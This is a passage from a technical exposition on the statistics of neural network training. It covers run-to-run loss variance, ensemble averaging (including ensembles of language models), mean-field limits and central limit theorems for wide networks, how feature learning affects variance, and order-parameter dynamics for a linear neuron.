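In the example with one training input, the fully trained output at the orthogonal test input has mean 0.159 and variance 0.462. If the target there is 0, the expected loss is $\tfrac12(0.159^2+0.462) = 0.244$, and the bias contributes only 0.013. The variance of the loss is $\tfrac12\cdot0.462^2+0.159^2\cdot0.462 = 0.118$, so its standard deviation is 0.344. The loss is never negative, but its standard deviation is larger than its mean because the distribution has a long right tail. The median loss is 0.11, and about a third of the runs have a loss above the mean.

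Suppose instead that the output took only the values 0.839 and −0.521, each in half of the runs. The mean, the variance and the expected loss of 0.244 would be the same. But the standard deviation of the loss would be 0.108, less than a third of the Gaussian value, because the two outputs are at similar distances from the target. The outputs of real networks are usually much closer to Gaussian. For an untrained ReLU network of width 100 and a target of 0, the excess kurtosis of 0.15 raises the standard deviation of the loss by less than 4%.

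Averaging over a large test set does not necessarily remove these fluctuations. With 1,000 mutually orthogonal test inputs, all orthogonal to the training input and all with target 0, the expected loss is still 0.244 and its standard deviation falls only to 0.10. The standard deviation would fall to 0.011 if the outputs at different inputs were independent. But the trained network's outputs at any two of these test inputs have a covariance of 0.121, so a network with an unusually large error at one input tends to have large errors at the others.

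### Averaging independent networks

Suppose we train $E$ networks on the same data from independent starting weights and use the average of their outputs as the prediction. The average has the same mean as a single network's output, but every covariance is divided by $E$. The expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb E[L_E] = \frac{1}{2Q}\sum_{i=1}^Q\Big(\Delta_i^2+\frac{\Sigma_{ii}}{E}\Big).$$

Deviations from the mean have random signs and partly cancel, as they do in repeated coin tosses. The bias is the same for every network, so it stays. In the example the bias is small, so averaging works very well:

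| Networks averaged | Expected loss | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| ∞ | 0.013 | 0 |

If the test target were 2 instead of 0, averaging the same ten networks would lower the expected loss only from 1.93 to 1.72, and averaging more networks could not bring it below 1.69.

Averaging infinitely many networks leaves only the error of the mean output. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) therefore equates the output of an infinite ensemble of very wide networks with the mean of the Gaussian process at every training time. After full training, this mean is the kernel-regression prediction.

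There is also an exact version of the argument, with no expectations in it. For any $E$ outputs $f_k$ with average $\bar f$,

$$\frac1E\sum_{k=1}^E\tfrac12(f_k-y)^2 = \tfrac12(\bar f-y)^2+\frac{1}{2E}\sum_{k=1}^E(f_k-\bar f)^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the averaged prediction is at least as good as its members are on average. It can still be worse than the best of them. In the example, about 30% of single networks have a loss below 0.036, the expected loss of an average of ten networks, but identifying them requires knowing the test target.

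In the infinite-width limit, a single network trained with its initial output subtracted has the same loss as an infinite ensemble, 0.013. At a width of 1,000, the remaining spread from the random kernel adds only about 0.0001 to the loss. But networks trained this way hardly disagree, even at inputs far from the training data, so their disagreement can no longer be used to measure uncertainty.

The factor $1/E$ requires independent deviations. If the deviations of any two networks have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

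$$\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{E}\Big)\,\Sigma_{ii},$$

which stays above $\rho\,\Sigma_{ii}$ for any number of networks. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten networks in the example would give an expected loss of 0.077 instead of 0.036.

Correlations of this kind also appear when one averages over possible training sets as well as starting weights, because networks trained on the same data share the errors due to that data. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, write the expected squared error of an ensemble as

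$$C_{\text{cross}}+\frac{C_{\text{self}}-C_{\text{cross}}}{E},$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one network and $C_{\text{cross}}$ the expected product of two networks' errors. The cross term contains the bias and the effect of an unlucky training set.

For cross-entropy, even the expected loss depends on the whole distribution of the outputs, but if the spread is small, it can be approximated well using the variance. With two classes and a single logit of variance $v$, averaging the logits of many networks lowers the expected loss by about $\tfrac12p(1-p)v$, where $p$ is the probability of one class at the mean logit. In the label-smoothing example, the test logit has mean 0.35 and variance 0.462. If the test label is the more probable class at the mean logit, averaging lowers the expected loss of 0.59 by about 0.05.

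### Predicted and measured spread of the loss

To compare the two formulas with real networks, Elsharkawy and colleagues trained an ensemble of 150 networks at each of several training-set sizes. Each network had two hidden layers, instead of one, with 30 neurons in each. The infinite-width formulas have the same form for deeper networks, but the kernels are different. The datasets were MNIST digits, CIFAR photographs and simulated readings from a particle detector. For the detector data, the network had to estimate an electron's energy from 22,885 measurements.

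On the image datasets, the networks had ten outputs, one per class. In the infinite-width limit the outputs are independent and have the same covariance, so the loss fluctuates less than with one output. If the bias were zero, ten outputs would reduce the ratio of the loss's standard deviation to its mean by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$.

In both the infinite-width calculation and the trained networks, the mean and the standard deviation of the test loss followed approximate power laws as the training set grew, but their ratio levelled off. Elsharkawy and colleagues suggest an explanation based on counting matrix factors. The variance of the loss contains twice as many factors of the inverse tangent kernel as the mean does, so the standard deviation scales like the mean. They call this a plausibility argument. It is rough because it treats all entries of the inverse kernel alike, although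 the diagonal entries grew with the training set while the others shrank.

A simpler condition would also keep the ratio constant. If more data shrinks the biases and standard deviations of the outputs by a common factor $r$ and leaves their correlations unchanged, the mean loss and its standard deviation both shrink by $r^2$. Whether real data satisfies this condition is an empirical question. For the image datasets, the infinite-width ratio settled only once the training set was large.

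Theory and experiment sometimes agreed only in order of magnitude. On CIFAR, the ratio rose sharply in the finite networks when the biases trained faster than the weights, which the infinite-width formulas did not predict. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent, the ratio for the detector data changed by more than a factor of 2, though it still hardly depended on the amount of data. If the losses are roughly Gaussian, the sampling error in a standard deviation estimated from 150 networks is about 6%, which is too small to explain these gaps.

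A ratio that does not depend on the amount of data would still be useful in practice, because one could calculate the leading corrections for finite width on a small training set and apply the result to a large one. For 2,000 training examples, these corrections need arrays with 16 trillion entries, whereas the infinite-width calculation needs matrices with 4 million. Elsharkawy and colleagues suggest using the ratio this way but have not yet done it.

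### Wider networks or more networks

Averaging several networks and widening a single network can both reduce the variation between training runs, and early experiments suggested that this reduction was the main reason wider networks perform better. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained networks with five hidden layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The test error of single networks fell slowly as the networks grew. When the outputs of 20 networks were averaged, the test error barely changed with size once the networks were large enough to fit the training data, so the larger networks' advantage came almost entirely from smaller variance between runs.

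They traced this variance to the random starting kernel, whose relative error is of order $1/\sqrt m$. In a deep network the number of weights $N$ grows as the square of the width, so the outputs deviate from their mean by order $N^{-1/4}$, which adds a squared error of order $N^{-1/2}$. In a two-layer network $N$ is proportional to $m$, so by the same argument the deviation is of order $N^{-1/2}$ and the added squared error is of order $N^{-1}$.

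This is compatible with the infinite-width formula, in which the variance at a test input stays above zero. Geiger and colleagues point out that the random starting function contributes a part of the variation that does not depend on width, while the random kernel contributes a part that shrinks as width grows. In their data the first part was negligible because the training set was large. It had 10,000 images, each described by only ten numbers, so most test images probably had close neighbours among the training images. With a single training input and an orthogonal test input, the starting function instead accounts for almost all of the variation.

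The argument also applies to the share of misclassified images, although this share is not a quadratic function of the outputs. A small deviation in the output shifts the boundary between the two classes. Small shifts from the best boundary in either direction raise the error in proportion to the square of the shift. In a further test with networks of about 16,000 weights, the error of an average of $n$ networks approached its limit of 2.1% at a rate of $1/n$.

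On the CIFAR10 photographs, single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 filters per layer classified between 67% and 72% of the test images correctly. Averaging 20 of them raised the accuracy to more than 80%, compared with about 77.5% for the widest single networks. Geiger and colleagues concluded that averaging several networks of intermediate size works best for a fixed computing budget. Averaging helps little when the networks are close to the smallest size that can fit the training data, because their outputs vary so much.

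*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) extended the comparison to networks whose hidden neurons change substantially. In these networks, as in those whose hidden neurons barely change, the variance of the output fell in inverse proportion to the width, and averaging several networks improved performance. The benefit of averaging therefore does not depend on training being linear.

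Four years later, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, reported a less favourable result for averaging, in which an ensemble of narrow networks did worse than one wide network. They trained image and language models, mostly using each example only once, under the deep-network counterpart of 1/m scaling, where the variance also falls as the width grows. The mean output depended on the width, and for narrow networks its difference from the mean output of wide networks was much larger than the variance.

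A small effect of this kind appears even in the linearised two-layer example. At training time 3, the mean output on the training input is 0.950 in the infinite-width limit. At a width of 100, random variation in the starting kernel lowers it to 0.943, ignoring changes in the kernel during training. A small kernel lowers a network's output by more than a large kernel raises it, so averaging the outputs does not remove the shortfall. Vyas and colleagues found another mechanism in deeper networks. The eigenvalues of the average kernel hardly changed with width, but in narrower networks a larger part of the target function lay along directions that are learned slowly.

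The two experiments probably gave different results because the networks trained for different lengths of time and on different data. Geiger and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset until the networks fitted it, so the networks had time to fit even the directions they learned slowly, and most of the remaining error was variance. A network that learns slowly is still behind at the end of a single pass through the data. Vyas and colleagues also trained repeatedly on a set of images with half of the labels wrong. The variance was much larger in that case, and some ensembles of narrower networks did better than ensembles of wider ones.

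### Ensembles of language models

Interest in averaging has returned because developers of language models may run short of new text and have to reuse old text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), two models with 300 million parameters each did better on a fixed dataset than one with 600 million. The advantage of several smaller models appeared once the total parameter count was large enough. Varying only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, gave most of the benefit.

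Yang and colleagues trained models for up to 40 passes through 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. On validation text, the average of four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model that was twice as wide and had about as many parameters as the four together. A nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms, so the ensemble gave the correct next token a probability about 17% higher, in the geometric mean. In a separate test with up to 20 models and 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging can remove fell approximately as $1/E$. That part was nearly constant over the first 1,000 steps and had grown about tenfold by the end of training.

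Because the variance grows late in training, an ensemble can train for longer before its validation loss starts to rise. In the fit of Yang and colleagues, the best stopping time for an ensemble of $E$ models increases as $E^{0.27}$, so it is about 45% later for four models than for one. Averaging can also make the best stopping time earlier. In the one-input example with target 0, training reduces the variance at the test input but increases the bias. The expected loss is lowest at training time 1.1 for a single network and at 0.1 for an average of ten.

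When data is not reused so heavily, a larger model usually still does better. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much averaging lowers the loss in several families of public models and in small models of their own. They call this reduction the spread, and it is the counterpart of the last term in the exact identity for squared error. It fell with the number of parameters as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger had a spread only 17% to 37% smaller. Under the $N^{-1/2}$ law of Geiger and colleagues, it would be 68% smaller. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues connect the slow decline to hard-to-predict tokens, on which models continue to disagree as they grow, but the power law remains unexplained.

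The models' shared error fell faster than the spread between them in every family. If both trends continue, averaging will eventually do better than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters. Most of the ensembles in the experiments had not reached that point, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

Building an ensemble takes less compute if one model is trained part of the way and then continued several times with different data orders. The resulting models are correlated, which limits how much error averaging can remove. According to a fit by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread of independently trained models, and branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%.

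## Averaging instead of summing: outputs that concentrate

When the output is an average over neurons, two very wide networks trained from different starting weights compute almost the same function, even though their weights change a lot during training. The tangent kernel also changes, so the linearised theory no longer applies. Instead, we track the distribution of the neurons' weights, and Gaussian fluctuations in the output appear as a correction of order $1/\sqrt m$.

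### The mean-field equation

Let $\theta_j = (a_j, w_j)$ stand for all the weights of neuron $j$ and $\varphi(\theta, x) = a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ for a neuron's contribution at input $x$. Renumbering the neurons does not change the output, which depends only on how the weights are distributed:

$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \varphi(\theta_j, x) = \int \varphi(\theta, x)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution that gives probability $1/m$ to the weights of each neuron. Before training, $\rho$ approaches the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn as $m$ grows.

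Since $1/m$ scaling needs a learning rate $m$ times larger, training time is now $\eta/m$ multiplied by the number of steps. Under gradient flow every neuron then moves with velocity

$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt} = v_t(\theta_j), \qquad v_t(\theta) = \mathbb E\big[(y - f_t(x))\,\nabla\varphi(\theta, x)\big],$$

where the average runs over the training examples and the gradient is with respect to $\theta$. The function $v_t$ is the same for all neurons. They influence each other only through the output $f_t$.

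Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, make this influence explicit by multiplying out the squared error. With $F(\theta) = \mathbb E[y\,\varphi(\theta,x)]$ and $R(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb E[\varphi(\theta,x)\,\varphi(\theta',x)]$, the velocity becomes

$$v_t(\theta_j) = \nabla F(\theta_j) - \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla R(\theta_j, \theta_k).$$

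The first term pushes a neuron towards weights that match the targets, and the sum pushes it away from weights whose output the other neurons already supply. Each neuron $k$ contributes only a share $1/m$ of that sum. In a network of 10,000 neurons, replacing one changes the velocity of the others by about one part in 10,000, so in the limit each neuron responds only to the average of the others. Two given neurons also become independent, because both respond to an average that is no longer random.

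Replacing the sum by an average over $\rho_t$ gives a closed equation. For any smooth function $\chi$ of one neuron's weights,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \chi\,d\rho_t = \int \nabla\chi\cdot v_t\,d\rho_t, \qquad f_t(x) = \int\varphi(\theta,x)\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

This is the mean-field equation. If $\rho_t$ has a density, the equation takes the form $\partial_t\rho_t = -\nabla\cdot(\rho_t v_t)$, which also describes a fluid that moves with velocity $v_t$ without gaining or losing mass. It is deterministic, so every sufficiently wide network follows the same path. It is also nonlinear, because $v_t$ depends on $\rho_t$ through the output, and it rarely has a closed-form solution.

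### A case with an exact solution

Take a network with the linear activation $\sigma(z) = z$, standard normal starting weights, and one training input $x = (1,0)$ with target $y$. Let $b_j$ be the hidden weight that multiplies the first coordinate. The weight $c_j$ of the second coordinate never receives a gradient and keeps its starting value. The other two follow $\dot a_j = (y-f)\,b_j$ and $\dot b_j = (y-f)\,a_j$. If $E$ is the accumulated error $\int(y-f)\,dt$, then

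$$a_j(t) = a_j\cosh E + b_j\sinh E, \qquad b_j(t) = b_j\cosh E + a_j\sinh E,$$

with the starting values on the right. Averaging $a_j(t)\,b_j(t)$ over infinitely many neurons gives the output $f = \sinh 2E$, and differentiating this gives

$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2\sqrt{1+f^2}\,(y-f).$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the same equation for two-layer linear networks trained on several orthogonal inputs. The factor $2\sqrt{1+f^2}$ is the tangent kernel at the training input. When the target is 1, it grows from 2 to 2.83 during training, whereas under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling it would stay at 2.

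Training ends at $E = 0.44$. A neuron that starts with $a_j = b_j = 1$ finishes with both weights at 1.55, and one that starts at $(1,-1)$ finishes at $(0.64,-0.64)$. These changes do not shrink as the network widens.

### The central limit theorem for trained networks

At finite width, the neurons are a random sample, and training makes them depend on each other. The fluctuations are nevertheless Gaussian in the limit. For any smooth $\chi$, the magnified deviation

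$$\sqrt m\,\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\chi(\theta_j(t)) - \int\chi\,d\rho_t\Big)$$

approaches a Gaussian variable $\omega_t[\chi]$ with mean zero. Any finite family of such averages is jointly Gaussian, even if they refer to different training times. Choosing $\chi = \varphi(\cdot,x)$ for each input of interest gives the result for outputs:

$$f(x) \approx f_t(x) + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,g_t(x),$$

where $f_t$ is the deterministic limit and the values of $g_t$ at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

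To see why, one can write down how $\omega_t$ changes during training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\omega_t[\chi] = \mathbb E\Big[(y-f_t(x))\;\omega_t[\nabla\chi\cdot\nabla\varphi(\cdot,x)]\Big] - \mathbb E\Big[g_t(x)\int\nabla\chi\cdot\nabla\varphi(\cdot,x)\,d\rho_t\Big] + \text{sampling noise}.$$

The first average describes how an unusual arrangement of neurons moves with the limiting velocity. The second appears because an output that is slightly too high or too low changes the error that drives all the neurons. A further term, containing the product of two deviations, is of order $1/m$, so it vanishes even when multiplied by $\sqrt m$. The remaining equation is linear in $\omega_t$. The starting deviation is Gaussian by the ordinary central limit theorem, and the sampling noise is Gaussian because it is a sum of many small contributions. Since the equation is linear, its solution is also Gaussian.

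Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved this for stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step. They keep $\eta$ fixed and let the number of steps grow in proportion to the width. Their theorem holds for any fixed training time, provided the activation function is smooth with bounded derivatives and the data and starting weights are bounded.

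Noise from sampling random examples appears in the theorem because the number of steps is proportional to the number of neurons. This noise contributes a variance proportional to the effective learning rate, here $\eta/m$. Random starting weights also contribute a variance of order $1/m$, so neither source dominates. If $\eta$ itself goes to zero at fixed training time, only the variance from the starting weights matters.

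Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022), in *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem*, extended the result to mini-batches. Using batches of $B$ examples divides the covariance of the sampling noise by $B$ but leaves the randomness of the starting weights unchanged, so the total variance falls toward a positive limit as $B$ grows. In simulations, they measured how much an average over the trained weights varied between networks. This variance fell as batch size increased, both for 1,000 networks of 800 neurons each on a regression task and for 30 ReLU networks of 10,000 neurons each on MNIST. The theorem does not cover the MNIST networks because of their activation function and cross-entropy loss.

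### Injected noise and the exponent 3/4

Some training methods add noise to the weights, for instance to help the weights leave saddle points of the loss. In the 2022 paper, Descours and colleagues add an independent Gaussian term $\varepsilon/m^\beta$ to each neuron's weights at every step. They prove that the mean-field limit is unaffected when $\beta > 1/2$, and that the central limit theorem holds when $\beta > 3/4$.

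A short count reproduces both thresholds. Suppose training takes $cm$ steps and $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The noise then adds a variance of

$$cm\cdot m^{-2\beta} = c\,m^{1-2\beta}$$

to each weight, which vanishes for large $m$ if $\beta > 1/2$. The central limit theorem, however, magnifies deviations by $\sqrt m$. The random directions of the noise largely cancel between neurons, but the added spread is positive for all of them and does not cancel. After magnification it is $c\,m^{3/2-2\beta}$. This vanishes only if $\beta > 3/4$, equals $c$ at $\beta = 3/4$, and grows with the width below that value.

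At $\beta = 3/4$, Descours and colleagues find this extra term in the equation for the average squared weight, and it grows linearly with the number of steps. They call this growth a divergence of the variance over time and conclude that the network's predictions become unstable. However, their proof covers only neurons with a single weight, and the variance in question is the spread of the weights inside each network. Since the extra term is the same in every run, it shifts the average of the fluctuations and does not by itself make runs differ more.

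In their simulation with 20,000 neurons, the magnified deviation followed the same curve for all exponents above 3/4 but deviated from that curve at 3/4 and below. With noise of variance 0.01 and $c = 8$, the extra term at $\beta = 3/4$ is 0.08. Without the magnification, it is less than 0.0006, so the effect on a single network of this width is tiny.

At $\beta = 1/2$ the noise is strong enough to change the limit. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) treats a version of this case, in which the mean-field equation gains a diffusion term that spreads the neurons over all possible weights.

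### The variance formula

The central limit theorem establishes that the fluctuations are Gaussian, but it leaves their variance as the solution of a random equation. In 2026 Descours and colleagues solved that equation. For the output at input $x$ after training time $T$, their formula reads

$$m\,\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) \to \mathrm{Var}\big(h_0(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{\eta}{B}\int_0^T \mathrm{Var}\Big[(y'-f_t(x'))\,G_t(x')\Big]\,dt .$$

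The variance on the left is over runs. On the right, the first variance is over the starting weights $\theta_0$ of one neuron, and the variance inside the integral is over one training example $(x',y')$.

The function $h_t(\theta)$ measures how much a neuron with weights $\theta$ at time $t$ affects the final output at $x$. At the end of training this is simply the neuron's contribution, so $h_T(\theta) = \varphi(\theta,x)$. Earlier values come from solving an equation backwards in time, and along the path $\theta(t)$ of a neuron they satisfy

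$$h_0(\theta_0) = \varphi(\theta(T),x) - \int_0^T\mathbb E\big[\varphi(\theta(t),x')\,G_t(x')\big]\,dt, \qquad G_t(x') = \int\nabla h_t\cdot\nabla\varphi(\cdot,x')\,d\rho_t .$$

$G_t(x')$ is how much a unit of error on example $x'$ at time $t$ eventually changes the output at $x$. A neuron that already supplies part of the target reduces the error, so the other neurons learn less. The integral in $h_0$ subtracts this reduction from the neuron's own final contribution. If $x$ is a training input and training fits it exactly, the two cancel, so $h_0$ is the same for all neurons and the starting weights cause no variance in the output at $x$.

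The second part of the variance formula accumulates sampling noise. Each random example moves the final output by an amount proportional to its error $y'-f_t(x')$ and to $G_t(x')$. If this product were the same for all examples, the choice of example would add no noise. The noise stops only when the network fits every example. This never happens with noisy labels, because the error on a fresh example includes the label noise however well the network has learned.

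The theory assumes a stream of new examples, so the second part includes randomness in which examples a run uses as well as in their order.

The two parts add without a cross term because the sampling noise is independent of the starting deviation. The 2022 proof also needs this independence to show that the limit is unique, but did not establish it. The 2026 paper supplies the missing proof. Its theorem assumes that each neuron's contribution is smooth with bounded derivatives and that the starting weights come from a bounded region.

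### The test on a cubic target

Descours and colleagues tested the formula on a problem with one-dimensional inputs. The target is $x^3$ for $x$ uniform between $-1$ and 1, plus noise with standard deviation 0.05. The network is an average of $\tanh(w_jx+b_j)$, so each neuron has two weights. All weights start from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. This falls just outside the theorem because a Gaussian has unbounded support.

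The comparison used 20,000 networks of width 2,000, each trained for 20,000 steps with a learning rate of 600 and batches of 20. Dividing the learning rate by the width gives an effective rate of only 0.3. The sampling error of the measured variance was below 1%.

To predict the variances, they solved the backward equation on a grid of values for $w_j$ and $b_j$. They used a single trained network of width 10,000 to approximate the path of $\rho_t$, rather than solving the mean-field equation directly. They repeated the calculation with 16 such networks to see how much the choice of network mattered. At the 25 inputs they checked, the predicted variances showed "good qualitative agreement" with the measured ones. They attribute most of the remaining differences to using a random network in place of the limit.

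This supports the formula when each neuron has two weights, but does not yet show that the method reduces computation. By Descours and colleagues' estimates, ignoring constant factors, training the 20,000 networks takes about $1.6\cdot10^{13}$ operations, while solving the backward equation on a grid of 10,000 points takes about $10^{13}$ for every test input. Training only 200 networks would take a hundredth as many operations and give the variance to within about 10%. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, so an image classifier would need a different way to solve the equation. They name such solvers as the next step.

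### Long training times

The limit theorems hold for any fixed training time, but the error bounds behind them can deteriorate quickly as training continues. When the output weights stay fixed, Mei and colleagues bound the difference between the loss of the real network and that of the mean-field limit by roughly

$$C e^{CT}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{m}} + \sqrt{(D+\log m)\,\frac{\eta}{m}}\right),$$

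where $D$ is the number of weights per neuron and the constant $C$ depends on the data and the activation function. The required width does not depend on $D$ unless $C$ does, which improved on an earlier result that needed many more neurons than $D$. The input dimension still restricts the effective learning rate $\eta/m$, which has to be well below $1/D$. But even with $C = 1$, the factor $e^{CT}$ is 22,000 at training time 10, and it takes about 500 million neurons just to offset it with $1/\sqrt m$. If the output weights also train, $T^3$ replaces $T$ in the exponent.

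Under such bounds, every small deviation could grow exponentially. Chen and colleagues show that under gradient flow the deviations often stay small or disappear. They compare the trained network with a network of $m$ neurons drawn independently from the final distribution $\rho_\infty$. In training, unlike in an independent draw, a random excess in the output produces an error signal that moves all the neurons to remove the excess.

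In the linear network with target 1, one can calculate both variances:

| Variance of the output, multiplied by $m$ | Training input | Orthogonal test input |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 |
| After training | 0 | 1.41 |
| Fresh neurons from the final distribution | 3 | 1.41 |

Gradient flow removes all the variance at the training input, where freshly drawn neurons would have three times the initial variance. There is no error signal at the orthogonal test input, so training does no better there than a fresh draw, and the variance rises by 41%. The variance at the test input still goes to zero as the width grows, and at a width of 1,000 the standard deviation is 0.038.

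Chen and colleagues prove a general version of the result for the training inputs. If there is no penalty on the weights and the mean-field limit fits the training data exactly, with a loss that falls faster than $t^{-4}$, then the time average of the variance on these inputs, multiplied by $m$, goes to zero. They cite a proof that the loss falls exponentially in a setting with no more training examples than input dimensions, but for larger datasets they assume the loss falls fast enough.

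If the limit does not fit the data exactly, for instance because of a penalty, the variance of a fresh draw is still an upper bound under further conditions on the final distribution. That bound is small when the output weights are small, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason for penalising the squares of those weights. In all these theorems the width goes to infinity before the training time does, and Chen and colleagues leave the opposite order open.

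Pham and Nguyen, in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks*, extend the fluctuation limit and the vanishing variance to networks with any number of layers. Their result allows a non-convex loss and a training distribution that isn't limited to finitely many examples, though they also assume sufficiently fast convergence. If a network learns the target on the whole distribution of inputs, its variance therefore vanishes at typical new inputs too. Neither paper includes sampling noise, so the second part of the variance formula would remain with noisy labels and a fixed $\eta$.

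### How feature learning changes the variance

Bordelon and Pehlevan multiply the average by $1/\gamma$ and the learning rate by $\gamma^2$, so that the output initially changes at the same speed for every $\gamma$. The neurons' contributions then have to shift by $\gamma$ to move the output by 1, so $\gamma$ controls the strength of feature learning. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives $1/m$ scaling, and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt m$ gives $1/\sqrt m$ scaling. They also subtract the initial output, which would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

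For small $\gamma$ the kernel is random but constant during training. With one training input, a target of $y$ and a kernel of $\lambda+\delta$ in a particular run, the error at time $t$ is $y\,e^{-(\lambda+\delta)t} \approx y\,e^{-\lambda t}(1-\delta t)$. If the kernel's variance is $\kappa/m$, the variance of the error is therefore

$$\frac{\kappa}{m}\,y^2t^2e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

The standard deviation starts at zero, peaks at $t = 1/\lambda$ and then decays toward zero. For the ReLU network with an input of length 1, $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 3$. At a width of 1,000 and a target of 1, the standard deviation reaches 0.020 at training time 1 and falls to 0.002 by time 5.

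For larger $\gamma$ the kernel changes during training, and fluctuations in the kernel and in the error affect each other. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated the combined effect, and their predicted variances closely matched those measured across 1,000 tanh networks of width 256, again with one training input. With stronger feature learning (larger $\gamma$), the variance at the training input peaked earlier and at a lower value. At a test input, the variance rose during training and levelled off at a value that was lower for larger $\gamma$.

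The linear network reproduces the effect at the test input. The weights follow the same formulas as before if $E$ now stands for $\gamma$ times the accumulated error. For a target of 1, training ends when $\sinh 2E = \gamma$. At an orthogonal test input, the variance of the change in output, multiplied by $m$, is then $2\cosh E\,(\cosh E-1)/\gamma^2$:

| Feature-learning strength $\gamma$ | Growth of the tangent kernel at the training input | Final test variance × $m$ |
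|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | none | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4.1-fold | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10-fold | 0.06 |

So a network that changes its neurons more can end up closer to its infinite-width limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute this to the way deviations at one time affect training at later times. It doesn't happen because the neurons become more alike, since in the tanh networks the kernel variance calculated by ignoring the neurons' influence on each other rises with $\gamma$.

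Finite networks approximate the infinite-width limit less accurately as the number of training examples grows. In a two-layer linear network with $P$ orthogonal inputs, the target lies along a single direction in the space of training outputs. The errors in the other $P-1$ directions are always zero at infinite width, but at finite width $m$ each has a variance of order $1/m$, which adds a term of order $P/m$ to the total squared error. Once $P$ is comparable to $m$, the Gaussian correction is no longer small and higher-order terms matter. Stronger feature learning also reduces this variance.

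The average over runs also differs from the infinite-width output, by an amount of order $1/m$. This shift is smaller than the standard deviation, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$, but both add terms of order $1/m$ to the expected squared error. The standard deviation enters as its square, the variance, while the shift is multiplied by the error that the network still has, so its term remains of this order until training has removed that error.

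In practice, the shift can be the larger problem. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10, and the narrow ones learned more slowly even after their eight outputs were averaged. The learning rate of the averaged network, fitted from its loss curve, fell short of its limit by an amount proportional to $1/m$ for wide networks. Below about 100 channels per layer, the $1/m$ correction alone did not account for the shortfall. The wide networks varied less between runs when compared at equal training accuracy of the averaged network, as the theory predicts, but varied more at equal training time because they were further along in training.

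In deeper networks, stronger feature learning does not always reduce variance. In a linear network of depth 4, a larger $\gamma$ could raise the peak variance of the training error, although the tangent kernel ended with less variance relative to its mean. On CIFAR-10, networks with 64 channels per layer still had lower output variance at larger $\gamma$, and their accuracy was roughly the same.

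## When a handful of numbers is enough: order parameters

Describing a network's outputs by their means and covariances takes more numbers as the number of inputs grows. A description of fixed size is possible when the inputs are high-dimensional Gaussian vectors and the target depends on only a few directions in input space. This description consists of overlaps between weight vectors, which physicists call order parameters. They determine the error averaged over all inputs, and they concentrate because the input dimension $d$ is large, even if the network has a single neuron.

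### One linear neuron

Take one neuron with the linear activation function and output $f(x) = w\cdot x/\sqrt d$. The target is $y = w^*\cdot x/\sqrt d$, where $w^*$ is a fixed vector of squared length $d$, and the coordinates of $x$ are independent standard normal variables. Training is one-pass, so each step uses a new example:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,(y-f)\,x .$$

For the rescaled vector $w/\sqrt d$, whose length is of order 1, this is a gradient step of size $\eta/d$. Two overlaps describe the state of training:

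$$\hat m = \frac{w\cdot w^*}{d}, \qquad q = \frac{|w|^2}{d}.$$

For fixed weights and a random input, $f$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $q$ and 1, and covariance $\hat m$. The average squared error is therefore $\varepsilon = q - 2\hat m + 1$, which is zero when $\hat m = q = 1$.

Inserting the update into the definitions gives the effect of one example on the overlaps:

$$\hat m \leftarrow \hat m + \frac{\eta}{d}(y-f)\,y, \qquad q \leftarrow q + \frac{2\eta}{d}(y-f)f + \frac{\eta^2}{d}(y-f)^2\,\frac{|x|^2}{d}.$$

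The factor $|x|^2/d$ is 1 up to a random error of order $1/\sqrt d$. Let $\tau$ be the number of examples divided by $d$. During a short interval of $\tau$, many examples arrive while the overlaps hardly change, so the sum of the random changes comes close to its average. The averages of $(y-f)y$, $(y-f)f$ and $(y-f)^2$ are $1-\hat m$, $\hat m - q$ and $q-2\hat m+1$. In the limit of large $d$, then,

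$$\frac{d\hat m}{d\tau} = \eta(1-\hat m), \qquad \frac{dq}{d\tau} = 2\eta(\hat m-q)+\eta^2(q-2\hat m+1).$$

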